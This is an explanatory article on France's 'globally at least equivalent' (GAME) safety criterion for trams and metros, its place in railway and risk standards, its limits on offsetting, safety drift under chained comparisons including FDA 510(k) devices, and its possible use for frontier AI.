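# The "globally at least equivalent" principle: certifying safety by comparison, across jurisdictions and for frontier AI

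## What does "globally at least equivalent" mean?

"Globally at least equivalent" (GALE) is a rule for deciding whether a new or changed system is safe enough. When a French city builds a tram line, for example, it must show that the line is no more dangerous overall than comparable lines already in service. "Globally" here means "overall", like the French *globalement*, not "worldwide". A new line can be worse than existing lines in one respect and still pass if it is at least as safe overall.

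France has written the rule into law for guided transport (systems that run on a track or guideway, such as metros, trams and some local railways) and, more recently, for automated road transport. Standards bodies have also included the rule in international documents on railway engineering and on risk management in general. Its wording changed in the process, which matters to anyone who wants to use the rule outside French transport.

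### Basic terms

Railway engineers define risk as the expected frequency of a loss combined with its expected severity. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to apply the rule in its guide *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). The guide uses the engineers' definition of risk but counts only harm to passengers and third parties. Both frequency and severity matter in a comparison. A line where doors often bruise passengers and a line with one bad derailment in fifty years could have a similar calculated risk, although few people would regard them as alike.

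Other fields define risk more widely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two such definitions. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. French transport law is closer to Guide 51, since it concerns injury and death and does not allow commercial gain to offset them.

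A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether a level of risk is acceptable. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, define acceptable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society and the enterprise. They also cite a Norwegian standard, NS 5814, which requires an organisation to set its criteria before starting the risk analysis. This order prevents analysts from choosing a criterion to fit a result they already know.

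GALE is a comparative risk acceptance criterion. The new system must match the safety level of an existing, accepted system, called the reference system. This may be the same tram line before a modification, or a different line that does a similar job.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system meets its requirements. For French guided transport projects that need state authorisation, an independent qualified organisation evaluates the safety demonstration, and the authorities then approve the safety files. A jurisdiction is a territory or legal system with its own authority to approve systems, such as a country, a US state or the EU. Because GALE bases approval on comparison with systems that a jurisdiction has already accepted, the same tram could in principle pass in one country and fail in another.

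### Names and legal history

In French, the principle is called GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent*. Older texts call the same principle GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". STRMTG, the French authority, translates GAME as "globally at least equivalent" in *General documents*, a web page listing its guides.

Article 5 of the decree of 9 May 2003 on the safety of guided public transport, reproduced in STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011), applied this duty to every new system and every modification of an existing one. The overall level of safety for users, operating staff and third parties had to be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of existing systems providing comparable services.

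Article 3 of the decree of 30 March 2017 keeps this structure and adds to it. The existing level of safety must now be interpreted in light of changes in the rules of the art, meaning the current standards, technical guides and recommendations for that kind of system, excluding binding regulation. A comparison with other systems must consider experience in operating them. The article also covers parts of a system and comparable functions, so a project can compare a braking system or a set of doors as well as a whole metro.

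The reference to the rules of the art is the most important of these additions. Read literally, the 2003 text let a builder match a system designed decades earlier to the standards of that time. Practice was stricter than the wording suggests, as STRMTG's 2011 guide already held that binding regulations set the reference wherever they exist, and that a recognised and relevant technical standard can also set it. The 2017 decree turned part of that practice into law, and the baseline now rises as standards improve.

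STRMTG applies the duty "in all circumstances", even to modifications too small to count as substantial. However, a project must demonstrate only the safety of the system's operation, which excludes vandalism, suspect packages, rescue procedures and the working conditions of maintenance staff. "Overall" therefore means the whole of a bounded system, and somebody has to define the boundary before any comparison can start.

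The newest extension of the principle is to automated road passenger transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains how to demonstrate equivalence there, under article R. 3152-2 of the French transport code.

The principle reached railway engineers outside France through EN 50126, the European standard on the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of railways. Its 1999 edition described GAMAB in an annex, next to two other criteria, ALARP and MEM. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued a worldwide counterpart, IEC 62278, in 2002. Both have since gone through a full revision:

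- CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), from the European committee for electrotechnical standards, has the three criteria in its Annex A, with GAME as the French one's name. The annex covers both qualitative arguments and numerical risk targets. An amendment, CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017/A1:2024* (2024), left the scope of the standard as it was.
- IEC (2025) replaced the 2002 standard in July 2025 with a two-part text derived from the European one. In the second part, the title of Annex A presents ALARP, GAME and MEM "as examples of risk acceptance criteria".

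In both documents the annex is "informative", which means that it contains guidance but no requirements. The main text allows comparison, under the heading "use of a reference system", as one of three routes, alongside following a code of practice and estimating the risk explicitly. A supplier working to the current railway standards can therefore choose GAME to set a criterion, whereas a French tram project must use it.

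### Two wordings of one principle

A different version of GALE appears in IEC 31010:2019, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques that IEC (2019) published jointly with ISO for use "in a wide range of situations". Standards Malaysia adopted it as an identical national standard, *MS IEC 31010:2021* (2021). Clause 6.1.6.2 lists GALE among the considerations an organisation may use when defining which risks it can accept.

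| | French decree of 2017, article 3 | IEC 31010:2019, clause 6.1.6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The overall safety of the new or changed system is at least equivalent to an existing level | Risk from one source may rise if risks from other sources have fallen by as much or more |
| Point of comparison | The existing level, given current rules of the art, or comparable systems, given experience with them | The same group of risks before the change |
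| What counts | The safety of users, operating staff and third parties | Risks with adverse consequences, in any sector |
| Status | Law | Guidance |

The French wording compares one system's level of safety with another level. The IEC wording is a permission to offset, that is, to accept more risk from one source because risk from another has fallen by at least as much. Under certain conditions the two come to the same thing. Suppose that every risk in a system can be put in a common unit, such as expected serious injuries per year, and that the total risk is simply the sum. Write *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on for the risks before a change and *r*₁′, *r*₂′ and so on for the risks after it. The IEC wording accepts a rise in the first risk if

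*r*₁′ − *r*₁ ≤ (*r*₂ − *r*₂′) + (*r*₃ − *r*₃′) + …

Moving the terms around gives

*r*₁′ + *r*₂′ + *r*₃′ + … ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

In words, the new total is no greater than the old one. The French wording requires the same when the system is compared with its own past and nothing else has changed.

An invented example shows where they differ. Each year, a tram line expects 2.0 serious injuries from trams striking pedestrians and 1.0 from doors trapping passengers. The operator brings in longer trams with better doors. Pedestrian injuries rise to 2.3 and door injuries fall to 0.6, so the total drops from 3.0 to 2.9. Under the IEC wording the change is acceptable, because the fall in door injuries outweighs the rise in pedestrian injuries. Now suppose that door standards have improved since the line opened, and that doors built to the current standard would cause only 0.5 injuries a year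 on the old trams. The existing level, interpreted according to the rules of the art, is then closer to 2.5 than to 3.0. At 2.9, the operator has a gap to close or justify, which the IEC wording would not reveal.

The IEC wording also gives the builders of a city's first tram line no baseline, since there are no earlier risks to rise or fall, while the French decree lets them look to comparable lines elsewhere. In addition, the IEC wording relies on treating amounts of risk from different sources as interchangeable. The decree refers only to an "overall level" and does not specify how the parts add up, and STRMTG's guidance rules out some of the trade-offs that simple addition would allow.

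The IEC wording comes from that guidance. The only source that Standards Malaysia's text gives for GALE is the French guide of 2011, which already contained limits on offsetting, but the clause omits them all. A reader who knows the principle only from IEC 31010 will take it for a general licence to trade risks, and French regulators have never applied it that way. The French wording is the sounder starting point for any use of GALE in a new field.

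### How GALE differs from ALARP and MEM

In the railway standards, the annex that contains GAME also contains two other criteria for deciding how safe is safe enough, each based on a different measure.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and is the usual criterion in Britain. The operator of a hazardous site must keep adding safety measures until the cost and effort of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under UKOPA (2025), guidance from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, companies applying this test consider both the risk to the person most exposed and the risk of an accident serious enough to concern society at large. ALARP is more demanding than GALE where a cheap improvement is available, since the operator has to make it even if the site is already as safe as comparable sites. The contrast is less sharp in practice,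 because HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for sites with major accident hazards, sets "relevant good practice" as the minimum, and good practice is a comparison with what others already do. The French rules of the art have much the same role.

MEM, or "minimum endogenous mortality", sets a limit using mortality statistics, without a reference system or a cost estimate. It starts from the lowest background death rate of any age group, that of older children and young teenagers, which railway engineers usually put at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, or one death a year among 5,000 people. A new technical system must not add noticeably to that rate. The added risk is usually capped at a twentieth of it, 10⁻⁵ per person per year, on the assumption that a person may be exposed to about twenty technical systems at once. Because this limit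 is absolute, an engineer can check a design against it only by estimating the design's absolute risk.

GALE spares the engineer that estimate, but it leaves open whether the existing level of safety is itself acceptable. *Is it safe enough?* (Van Veen, 2014), a conference paper by a consultant at Lloyd's Register Rail Europe, makes this point about the EU's common method for assessing changes to railways, which also allows comparison with similar systems: "The premise is that the current situation is safe." If the premise is wrong, a comparison will carry the error into every later system.

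STRMTG warns in both its 2011 and 2022 guides that a new system cannot get permission to operate by being equivalent to one whose safety is unsatisfactory, so conformity with a line already in service is not always enough. This safeguard works only because someone other than the applicant, in this case the state's inspectors, has judged the reference system and can refuse it. GALE applies an earlier judgement about acceptable risk to a new case, and it cannot supply that judgement where nobody has made one.

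A comparison can also require a new technology to be safer than existing ones. In *How Safe is "Too" Safe?*, an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency, Black and Niehaus list comparison with accepted technologies among the three most common ways to set an acceptable level of risk. They mention a proposal that a new technology should carry at most a tenth of the risk of well-established ones. "At least equivalent" is a fairly lenient policy choice about how much to require of new technologies.

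### Why the rule is of interest for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several companies that develop them publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these frameworks against practice in high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It gives them low scores and describes the field as nascent.

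Absolute estimates of risk are hard to defend in such a field. Van Veen warns that when engineers estimate the risk of something entirely new, most of their data are educated guesses and they can only identify the risks they can imagine. Ziosi and colleagues find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on frontier AI. Under a comparative rule, a developer could show that one model or set of safeguards is no worse than another without knowing the probability of a catastrophe under either. Some developers already reason this way when they assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. But the French rule also requires a reference system that an authority has examined and accepted, and a frontier developer would have to find one.

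## How is equivalence shown for a new system?

To show equivalence, the project team divides the system into parts, lists the accidents that could happen, and justifies a safety measure for every risk it finds. STRMTG does not expect the team to compare one overall risk figure with another. Comparison with an existing system is one way to justify a measure, but the team has to look for an applicable standard first.

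The method comes from the guide that STRMTG issued on 17 February 2022, after consulting manufacturers such as Alstom, operators such as Paris's RATP, and assessment bodies. The guide is not binding, but a project that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement. A project may use a different method if an independent assessor evaluates it and the state's inspectors formally accept it.

### Regulation first, then three means of proof

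Where a binding regulation covers a component, the component must comply, and the project can obtain an exemption only if the regulation itself provides for one. Beyond regulation, STRMTG accepts three means of proof, alone or in combination:

- conformity with the rules of the art, such as a European standard or one of STRMTG's own technical guides;
- comparison with an existing system or subsystem that provides comparable services or functions;
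- explicit risk analysis, in which engineers examine how each potential accident could happen and show that the design meets a safety target set beforehand.

These are the three routes of EN 50126. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) also describes them in the EU's common safety method, which gives codes of practice and reference systems equal status and reserves explicit estimation for cases where neither can be used. STRMTG ranks the first two, so a project may use comparison when no applicable and relevant rules of the art exist. This makes it harder for a builder to avoid a demanding new standard by choosing as its reference an old tram that met weaker requirements. A builder can still depart from a voluntary standard if it shows that its own requirements are equivalent, and it can choose explicit risk analysis even where a standard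 exists.

Standards change during the years it takes to build a metro, so STRMTG freezes the applicable standards when a project settles how it will demonstrate safety. For a new line, this happens in the preliminary safety file, which the project submits before construction. Under the Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), which contains the GALE rule, approval of that file also counts as approval of the list of standards.

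In the 2011 edition of its guide, STRMTG drew the sequence as a flowchart for a single sub-assembly, such as a braking unit. The first step is to check whether a regulation applies, and the second is to check whether a relevant technical standard exists. The third is to check whether the new sub-assembly matches a comparable one already in service and will work under similar conditions. If none of these steps gives an answer, the sub-assembly needs its own safety study, covering every accident on a system-wide list.

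### Why safe parts do not prove a safe whole

The demonstration has two halves, one for each part of the rule's name. "Globally" means that the safety approach covers the whole system. The team starts from a generic list of accidents that STRMTG has drawn from the operation of existing lines, such as collisions, derailments and people struck by vehicles. The team identifies the risks that arise when the system works as a whole and turns them into safety requirements for each subsystem and interface. It then tracks every requirement through design, construction, operation and maintenance. For example, if a brake is safe only with a monthly inspection, that inspection has to be included in the operator's maintenance rules.

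To show that a system is "at least equivalent", the team justifies its measure for each requirement as sufficient, preferably because the measure conforms to a recognised standard, or otherwise because comparable systems already use it with a good record.

STRMTG treats both halves as necessary because it considers every guided transport system unique, with its own interfaces between subsystems and with its surroundings. A tram and a platform can each meet their own standards and still leave a dangerous gap where the platform curves. The French environment ministry (Ministère de l'Écologie) had already warned about this in its *Circulaire du 21 octobre 2008* (2008), an instruction to prefects, the state's representatives in each French department. The ministry wrote that projects often relied on conformity with standards to justify their safety, but that conformity did not necessarily guarantee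 the safety of the whole system.

The same reasoning explains why France authorises guided transport system by system. In 2011, STRMTG contrasted this with the regime for cars, in which a model can obtain one national type approval and then drive on any road. The ministry's circular told prefects not to grant any stand-alone approval of rolling stock. The 2017 decree relaxed this by creating a separate procedure for projects that involve only vehicles. *Acquisition ou modifications des véhicules* (2022), STRMTG's guide to that procedure, still requires the buyer of new trains to consider the whole system, including how the trains fit the platforms, the track and the signalling, and whether they can tow or push the trains already in service.

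A team that cannot justify one of the halves has to add compensating measures, within STRMTG's limits on offsetting, and show that the system is safe against each potential accident.

### Proof by listing differences

Much of a new tram line usually consists of equipment that already runs elsewhere, and STRMTG accepts that builders may legitimately want to avoid repeating an existing safety demonstration. Under STRMTG's "approach by differences" (*approche par écarts*), they can start from a reference system, list every way the new system differs from it, and address each difference.

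The state's inspectors must accept the reference system. The team must also understand it completely, including its configuration, the limits on its use and any duties that operators and maintenance staff have under its safety analysis. Suppose a train is safe on its home line partly because the line has a low speed limit in tunnels. A team unaware of the limit will not notice that its own faster line lacks this protection. The team must also justify its claim that its list of differences between the two systems is complete, and the list must cover conditions of use and maintenance as well as equipment.

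Each difference then needs an assessment. Some differences will have no effect on safety, but others need treatment, such as a design change or a new operating rule, before the system can meet the criterion. STRMTG stresses that the decree requires a comparison of safety levels and not only of systems, so two lines can look different and still be equivalent.

A project using this approach must still describe the new system in full and supply the evidence that the reference system is safe. The Ministère de l'Écologie took the same position in 2008. If a project's rolling stock or ground-level power supply resembled an authorised one, the project could justify only the differences, but it still had to submit the complete set of files.

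The approach is simplest for repeat orders of vehicles. A city might buy twenty trams with an option on ten more and take up the option six years later. The buyer then prepares what STRMTG calls a file of intent, which lists all technical differences between the authorised trams and the new batch. The file must also list the differences between the standards behind the original design and those that would apply to a design started now, so even identical trams can have differences to explain.

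Exhaustiveness is the hardest condition to satisfy, because nobody can assess a difference that is missing from the list. STRMTG therefore requires an independent reviewer to examine how the team looked for differences, which standards it used and why it accepted each difference. If the reviewer is not independent enough, STRMTG can demand an assessment by a formally qualified body.

If no difference is substantial, the city does not have to submit new safety files, but someone independent of the manufacturer must still certify that each tram conforms to the authorised type. If STRMTG finds a substantial difference, the full procedure applies. A 2025 amendment to the decree requires a prefect's authorisation for every vehicle that enters service, but STRMTG's *Modifications du décret STPG* (2025), a slide presentation on the changes, confirms that differences are still analysed for repeat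 orders.

### Which systems can serve as a reference

STRMTG restricts the choice of reference because the reference sets the safety level that the new system must reach. The reference may be the system that the project is modifying or another one with comparable services or functions, and its operating conditions must be comparable. It must be the same type of system, such as a metro for a metro project, although the guide allows adaptation where several types share a function. Its safety objective must also be relevant, which the 2011 edition explained as reflecting a high level of safety. A foreign system can qualify under further conditions.

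A project may use different references for different subsystems. STRMTG recommends using few references and giving special attention to the interfaces between subsystems. A combination of one line's doors with another line's signalling may be new even if both have been in use for years.

The reference must have been in operation for at least two years with a favourable record, meaning that no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. The 2011 edition had no minimum period. Two years is long enough to expose frequent problems, but it reveals little about rare ones. Suppose that a line has one serious derailment every fifty years on average, and that derailments occur independently at a constant rate. The probability of none in two years is

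e^(−2/50) ≈ 0.96.

A line ten times as dangerous, with a derailment every five years on average, would still have a probability of e^(−2/5) ≈ 0.67 of going two years without one. It would then pass the two-year test as far as derailments are concerned. Near-accidents are more common than accidents, so they make the record more informative, but the case for a reference system has to rest mainly on its design, its original safety file and the inspectors' judgement.

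If the reference system is old, the team also identifies every difference between current standards and those that applied to the reference, then closes or justifies each gap. STRMTG prefers reference systems that entered service recently, which usually have fewer gaps.

STRMTG warns that looking for a comparable system does not always make sense for the layout of a tram line in city streets. A junction's safety depends on local traffic, speeds and types of road user, which are hard to transfer to another site. A project can use experience of a clearly identified risk in a particular layout, but it must also take account of regulation or relevant standards.

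### Innovations and the limits of numbers

When a device has neither an applicable standard nor a comparable predecessor, the project has to analyse its risks explicitly. For a new vehicle, STRMTG asks for a list of feared events and their causes, including causes outside the system, and for measures against each one. The team also presents a matrix showing which combinations of frequency and severity are acceptable. It has to justify the safety target for an innovative device by the risks of its failure or malfunction. STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* provides a similar fallback for automated road transport.

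Equivalence means less when there is no earlier device to match. The project then shows only that the new device is no worse than a target, which the project proposes and the state reviews. The 2022 guide gives no number for that target, so engineers need another criterion for acceptable risk. Bianco and his co-authors, who worked in the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways, took theirs partly from MEM, the criterion based on background mortality. In the method they describe, the usual MEM limit applies to passengers, and the limit for train drivers is ten times as high. If the risk is above the limit, safety measures are compulsory at any cost. If it is below, the department compares costs and benefits under ALARP.

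An innovation may need this treatment only for its first use. Once it has run for two years with a favourable record, it can become a candidate reference for later projects. Since 2025, builders have also been able to seek permission to test an unauthorised vehicle, without passengers, on a line already in service. STRMTG's *Dossier de Gestion de l'Innovation* (2026) describes the file they use to apply. The tests must not reduce the line's safety, and the project must still go through the normal authorisation procedure before it can carry passengers.

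An explicit analysis can be quantitative, qualitative or both. For a whole system, STRMTG considers a purely quantitative demonstration unsuitable because there are too many factors and they are too complex. An overall figure for a tram line would have to combine equipment failures with driver errors and the behaviour of motorists at every junction. Engineers may have good data on a relay but almost none on how motorists will react to a new road layout.

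The total also depends on how engineers weigh large accidents against small ones. In the Swiss method, they multiply the risk by an aversion factor of 0.8 times the square root of the severity. A hundred accidents with one death each then count as 100 × 0.8 = 80, whereas one accident with a hundred deaths counts as 100 × 0.8 × √100 = 800, ten times as much for the same number of deaths. Bianco and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of aversion is controversial, so two competent teams could agree on every accident rate but still disagree on which line is safer.

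STRMTG accepts that numbers may be the best form of proof for a single function. A function such as detecting an obstruction in a door has few ways to fail, and engineers can test it thousands of times.

### A worked example: train doors

The 2022 guide includes a model table for presenting a safety demonstration, with one row for each point to check. The table derives from a blank form in *Présentation de la démarche de construction et de démonstration de la sécurité* (de Labonnefon, 2006) and adds a column for the means of proof and a completed example. The example covers train doors that detect obstructions, such as a passenger's arm. The doors conform to EN 14752, a European standard for train doors, so the row is short and its status is "closed".

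Now suppose that the manufacturer replaces the door's pressure-sensitive edge with a camera, that the standard does not cover the camera, and that no line in service uses one. In the table below, the middle column follows STRMTG's example and the right-hand column is invented.

| Heading in the model table | Doors that meet the standard | Doors with the new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystem and component | Rolling stock, doors | Rolling stock, doors |
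| Point to check | Obstruction detection | Obstruction detection |
| Means of proof | Conformity with the rules of the art | Explicit risk analysis |
| Standard or reference system | EN 14752 | None for the camera |
| Differences | Not applicable | Camera replaces pressure-sensitive edge |
| GALE assessment | Satisfactory | Awaiting analysis and tests |
| Measures needed | Not applicable | Train cannot depart if the camera fails; regular lens cleaning |
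| Evidence | Document showing conformity | Risk analysis and test results |
| Status | Closed | Open |

The team has to prove the detection function again from the beginning, including how the camera could miss an arm or a bag strap, for example in poor light or with a dirty lens. It must also re-examine the interfaces, because the control system that keeps the train from departing now depends on a signal from the camera, whose performance depends on the lighting at each platform. The cleaning schedule becomes a requirement for the operator. The door panels are as strong as before, so that row can stay closed as long as the camera does not affect them.

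Suppose the old edge misses one obstruction in 10,000 and the team adopts this rate as its target. If the camera's true miss rate were one in 10,000, the probability of no misses in *n* independent tests would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 tests. A camera that passes 30,000 tests without a miss therefore meets the target with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the tests represent the conditions on real platforms. A test rig could run these tests in weeks, but no comparable test exists for a whole tram line.

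If another French metro had used the same camera for three years with a favourable record, the team could instead name that metro as its reference. The other metro might have brighter stations, straighter platforms or an older version of the camera's software. The team would have to list and assess each difference, but it could rely on the existing safety demonstration for the rest.

On a line already in service, changing the sensor could also require a new authorisation. Under the Premier ministre's decree, a modification is substantial if it changes the demonstration in the line's safety file. Replacing a standard door sensor with one that needs its own risk analysis would very probably change that demonstration.

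### Who assesses and who approves

The applicant is normally the public authority that organises transport in the area. It chooses the reference systems and also appoints the independent body to assess the project. To limit the risk that the applicant picks a lenient assessor, the decree requires the body to be independent of the project's owner, designer, builder and operator. Nobody may assess a system that they helped to design, build or operate in the previous five years. The body must also be approved by STRMTG's director or accredited by the national accreditation body. The director's approval lasts five years, and the director can suspend or withdraw it.

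The assessor reports on safety, but the prefect decides, with STRMTG examining the technical case. A new urban line goes through three stages:

1. At the outset, the applicant submits a safety definition file with the main risks and the means of meeting the GALE objective. The prefect gives an opinion.
2. Before construction, the applicant submits the preliminary safety file with the assessor's report. Work cannot start until the prefect approves it.
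3. Before the line opens, the applicant submits the safety file and a second assessor's report. The file must demonstrate that the line can meet the objective throughout its life, and the prefect then decides whether to authorise service.

If the prefect does not respond within three months of receiving a complete preliminary or final file, the silence legally counts as a refusal.

The assessor has no veto. In 2008 the Ministère de l'Écologie told prefects that an applicant could depart from the assessor's recommendations if it justified doing so, and that inspectors should then be particularly vigilant. The current decree requires the safety files to describe how the applicant has responded to the assessor's observations.

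The 2025 amendment loosened some of the conditions for assessors. According to STRMTG, an assessor's independence is now judged in relation to the authorisation procedure in question, or to just part of the system if the authorisation covers only that part. A lead assessor now needs five years' experience in the last ten, down from eight in the last fifteen. STRMTG wants to keep enough qualified assessors available, which is difficult in a small industry where many people who understand trams have worked for the companies that build or run them.

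## How can safety still decline under the rule?

Safety can decline even when a project has an independent assessor, an accepted reference system and a complete list of differences. Designers can accept more of one kind of harm in return for less of another, although French regulators limit these trade-offs. Each new system can also be slightly worse than the one before it, until the newest is much worse than the original. The evidence here on repeated comparison comes from the United States, where regulators clear most medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones.

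### Offsetting as a sum

When every risk is measured in a common unit, offsetting requires that the new system's total expected harm be no greater than the reference system's. The invented figures below give expected serious casualties per billion passenger-kilometres, where one passenger-kilometre is one passenger carried one kilometre.

| Accident type | Reference line | New line |
|---|---|---|
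| Collisions | 4 | 5 |
| Derailments | 2 | 2 |
| Pedestrians struck | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The new line passes the test on total casualties by a margin of two, but it fails under the French guide. STRMTG separates "collective" accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, from "individual" ones, such as a tram striking a pedestrian or a train dragging a passenger. A project may not offset an increase in collective risk with a reduction in individual risk. Here collective harm rises from 6 to 7, and the only offsetting gain is the fall in pedestrian casualties, which are an individual risk.

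STRMTG justifies the ban by the severity of collective accidents and their potential impact in the media, which it links to public aversion to disasters. The media argument is open to challenge, because if the city rejects the new line and keeps building lines like the old one, it accepts two more serious casualties per billion passenger-kilometres in order to avoid the kind that attracts media coverage. A better argument for the ban is that engineers can measure the trade's gain more reliably than its loss. Trams strike pedestrians often enough for engineers to measure the rate, but serious collisions are rare, so the estimates are rough.

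The ban applies in one direction only. The guide does not prohibit offsetting more pedestrian casualties with fewer collisions, so it would not rule out a line with 2 casualties from collisions, 1 from derailments and 12 from striking pedestrians, for a total of 15. The builder would still have to justify its measures against pedestrian accidents.

STRMTG also excludes any safety gain from travellers who switch from cars to the tram. Suppose car travel causes 30 serious casualties per billion passenger-kilometres. A tram line that causes 25 would make each former driver safer, even though its casualty rate would be over 50% higher than the reference line's 16. If builders could count that gain, almost any tram would pass, and STRMTG expects that the safety of future systems would inevitably decline. The exclusion has a drawback where a city can afford only the cheaper, less safe tram, because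 the alternative may be no tram at all. GALE sets a standard only for trams, so a city has to weigh trams against cars in some other way.

Other offsets are still allowed, and STRMTG requires them when part of the structure falls short. The project must then compensate with a gain in another structural feature or make the shortfall acceptable through an operating or maintenance rule, and it must justify the choice. On the invented line, the builder could fit automatic braking or lengthen the gap between trams. If either measure brought collision casualties back to 4, the total would fall to 13 and the line would no longer break the ban. Operating rules are the weaker remedy because staff have to follow them every day the line runs.

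### Why totals can mislead

The example assumes that every cell can have a meaningful number. IEC's *Risk management* (2019), the catalogue of techniques that contains the offsetting clause, includes a warning that risk "cannot always be tabulated easily" as events, consequences and likelihoods.

Many safety teams use scores instead of casualty estimates, for example 1 for a minor risk, 2 for a serious one and 3 for a catastrophic one. These scores rank risks but don't measure how much worse one is than another, so their sum has no clear meaning. Suppose the reference system has two serious risks (2 + 2 = 4) and the new system has one catastrophic and one minor risk (3 + 1 = 4). The totals are equal, but if the team had scored the same levels 1, 2 and 10, they would be 4 and 11. A team that has only scores can compare two systems risk by risk, but it has no basis for offsetting an increase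 in one risk against a decrease in another.

Casualty estimates avoid this problem, but an average treats many small accidents the same as one disaster with the same total number of deaths. Engineers can give large accidents extra weight, as in the Swiss method, or use an F-N diagram, a technique in IEC's catalogue that plots how often accidents kill at least *N* people for each *N*. Two systems with the same average can have very different curves.

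Averages for rare disasters are also uncertain. If the true derailment figure on the new line is 6 instead of 2, its total is 18 and it fails. Engineers could be wrong by that much about an accident that has never happened on the line. When both lines use the same track and vehicles, the same error affects both totals and largely cancels out, which is a strength of comparison. The error remains where the designs differ, which is also where a builder is likely to need an offset.

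Engineers make a subtler error when they assess dependent risks in isolation. They can still add the expected harms of related accidents if they estimate each one with the rest of the system in its actual state. Suppose each of two brakes fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail on one trip in a million. If the brakes share a power supply that fails on one trip in 10,000, both fail about a hundred times as often. A single change can also affect several rows of the table. A fence that keeps pedestrians off the track might slow passengers' escape after a collision, so an engineer who counts only the pedestrian casualties it prevents would overstate its benefit.

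### Who bears the shifted risk

Offsetting can move harm from one group to another. On the invented line, pedestrians become safer while people in the vehicles become less safe. IEC notes that an opportunity for one party may be a threat to another, but a single total combines the harm to both. The French decree's "overall" level of safety leaves open whether users, staff and third parties must each be at least as safe as before.

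The ban on trading collective risk for individual risk gives passengers some protection, since they are the most likely victims of a derailment or an onboard fire. Pedestrians have no equivalent safeguard, even though many get no benefit from the tram.

Measuring casualties per passenger-kilometre can also hide a rise in their yearly number. Suppose the reference line carries one billion passenger-kilometres a year and the new line carries two billion. Pedestrian casualties fall from 10 to 7 per billion passenger-kilometres, but the yearly number rises from 10 to 14. The new line is more dangerous for the people who live beside it, even though its casualty rate is lower. A regulator who wants to protect them needs a separate limit for each exposed group, as well as a limit on the total.

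### How small increases compound

Suppose now that assessors accept a new line as equivalent if it causes up to 2 per cent more harm than its reference, because the difference seems too small to matter. Each line then becomes the reference for the next. If every builder uses the full tolerance, the harm after *n* generations is 1.02ⁿ times the original. After 20 generations this is

1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49,

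an increase of about 49 per cent, although every line passed its own comparison. After 35 generations the harm has doubled. The arithmetic is the same for trams, hip implants or AI models.

A strict rule of "no worse" would not allow this, because if C is no worse than B, and B is no worse than A, then C is no worse than A. Drift requires some slack in the comparison, and imprecise measurement creates slack even when the rule allows none. To tell a true difference of 2 per cent from chance, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, an analyst would need records of roughly 20,000 accidents on each system. No tram line has nearly that many, so in practice an assessor cannot distinguish "no worse" from "2 per cent worse".

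A regulator could stop the compounding by comparing every new line with the same original line. Harm could then never exceed the original line's by more than 2 per cent. But after some decades, this fixed reference would require much less safety than engineers could easily achieve.

### How chains form among medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared medical devices by comparison for decades. Under its 510(k) route, a manufacturer must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, count more than 3,000 clearances by this route in 2022, compared with fewer than 200 devices through the three other common routes combined. Those three include premarket approval, the more demanding route for high-risk devices.

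To be equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technological characteristics or different ones with evidence that it is as safe and effective. The predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, for which the law required no clinical testing, or one that the FDA has moved out of the high-risk class. It can also be a device that itself went through 510(k), so chains of predicates can form. The manufacturer chooses the predicate and may combine several.

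Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced such chains for all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Manufacturers typically named a single predicate, but the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations when each predicate's own predicates were included. Zargar and Carr could trace 70 per cent of the meshes with known predicates back to products from before 1976, and missing records prevented them from tracing the rest further. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, and the FDA's public files contained no clinical data for any of the eleven.

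Twelve of the 74 meshes with known predicates, or 16 per cent, descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. Those three were on the market for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to use them as predicates. A mesh descended from a recalled one does not necessarily have the same flaw, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that the inheritance of flaws is hard to quantify.

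Chains of clearances can also end in a device very different from the first. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use "predicate creep" for the build-up of small changes over repeated clearances. They examined the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 different devices in its ancestry across 15 FDA product codes, including a gauze dissector and a positioning system that the FDA groups with operating tables. The robot combined features of several well-understood tools into a new type of machine. A change of product code is a sign of new technology, not necessarily of danger, so the method is best at finding chains that deserve a closer look.

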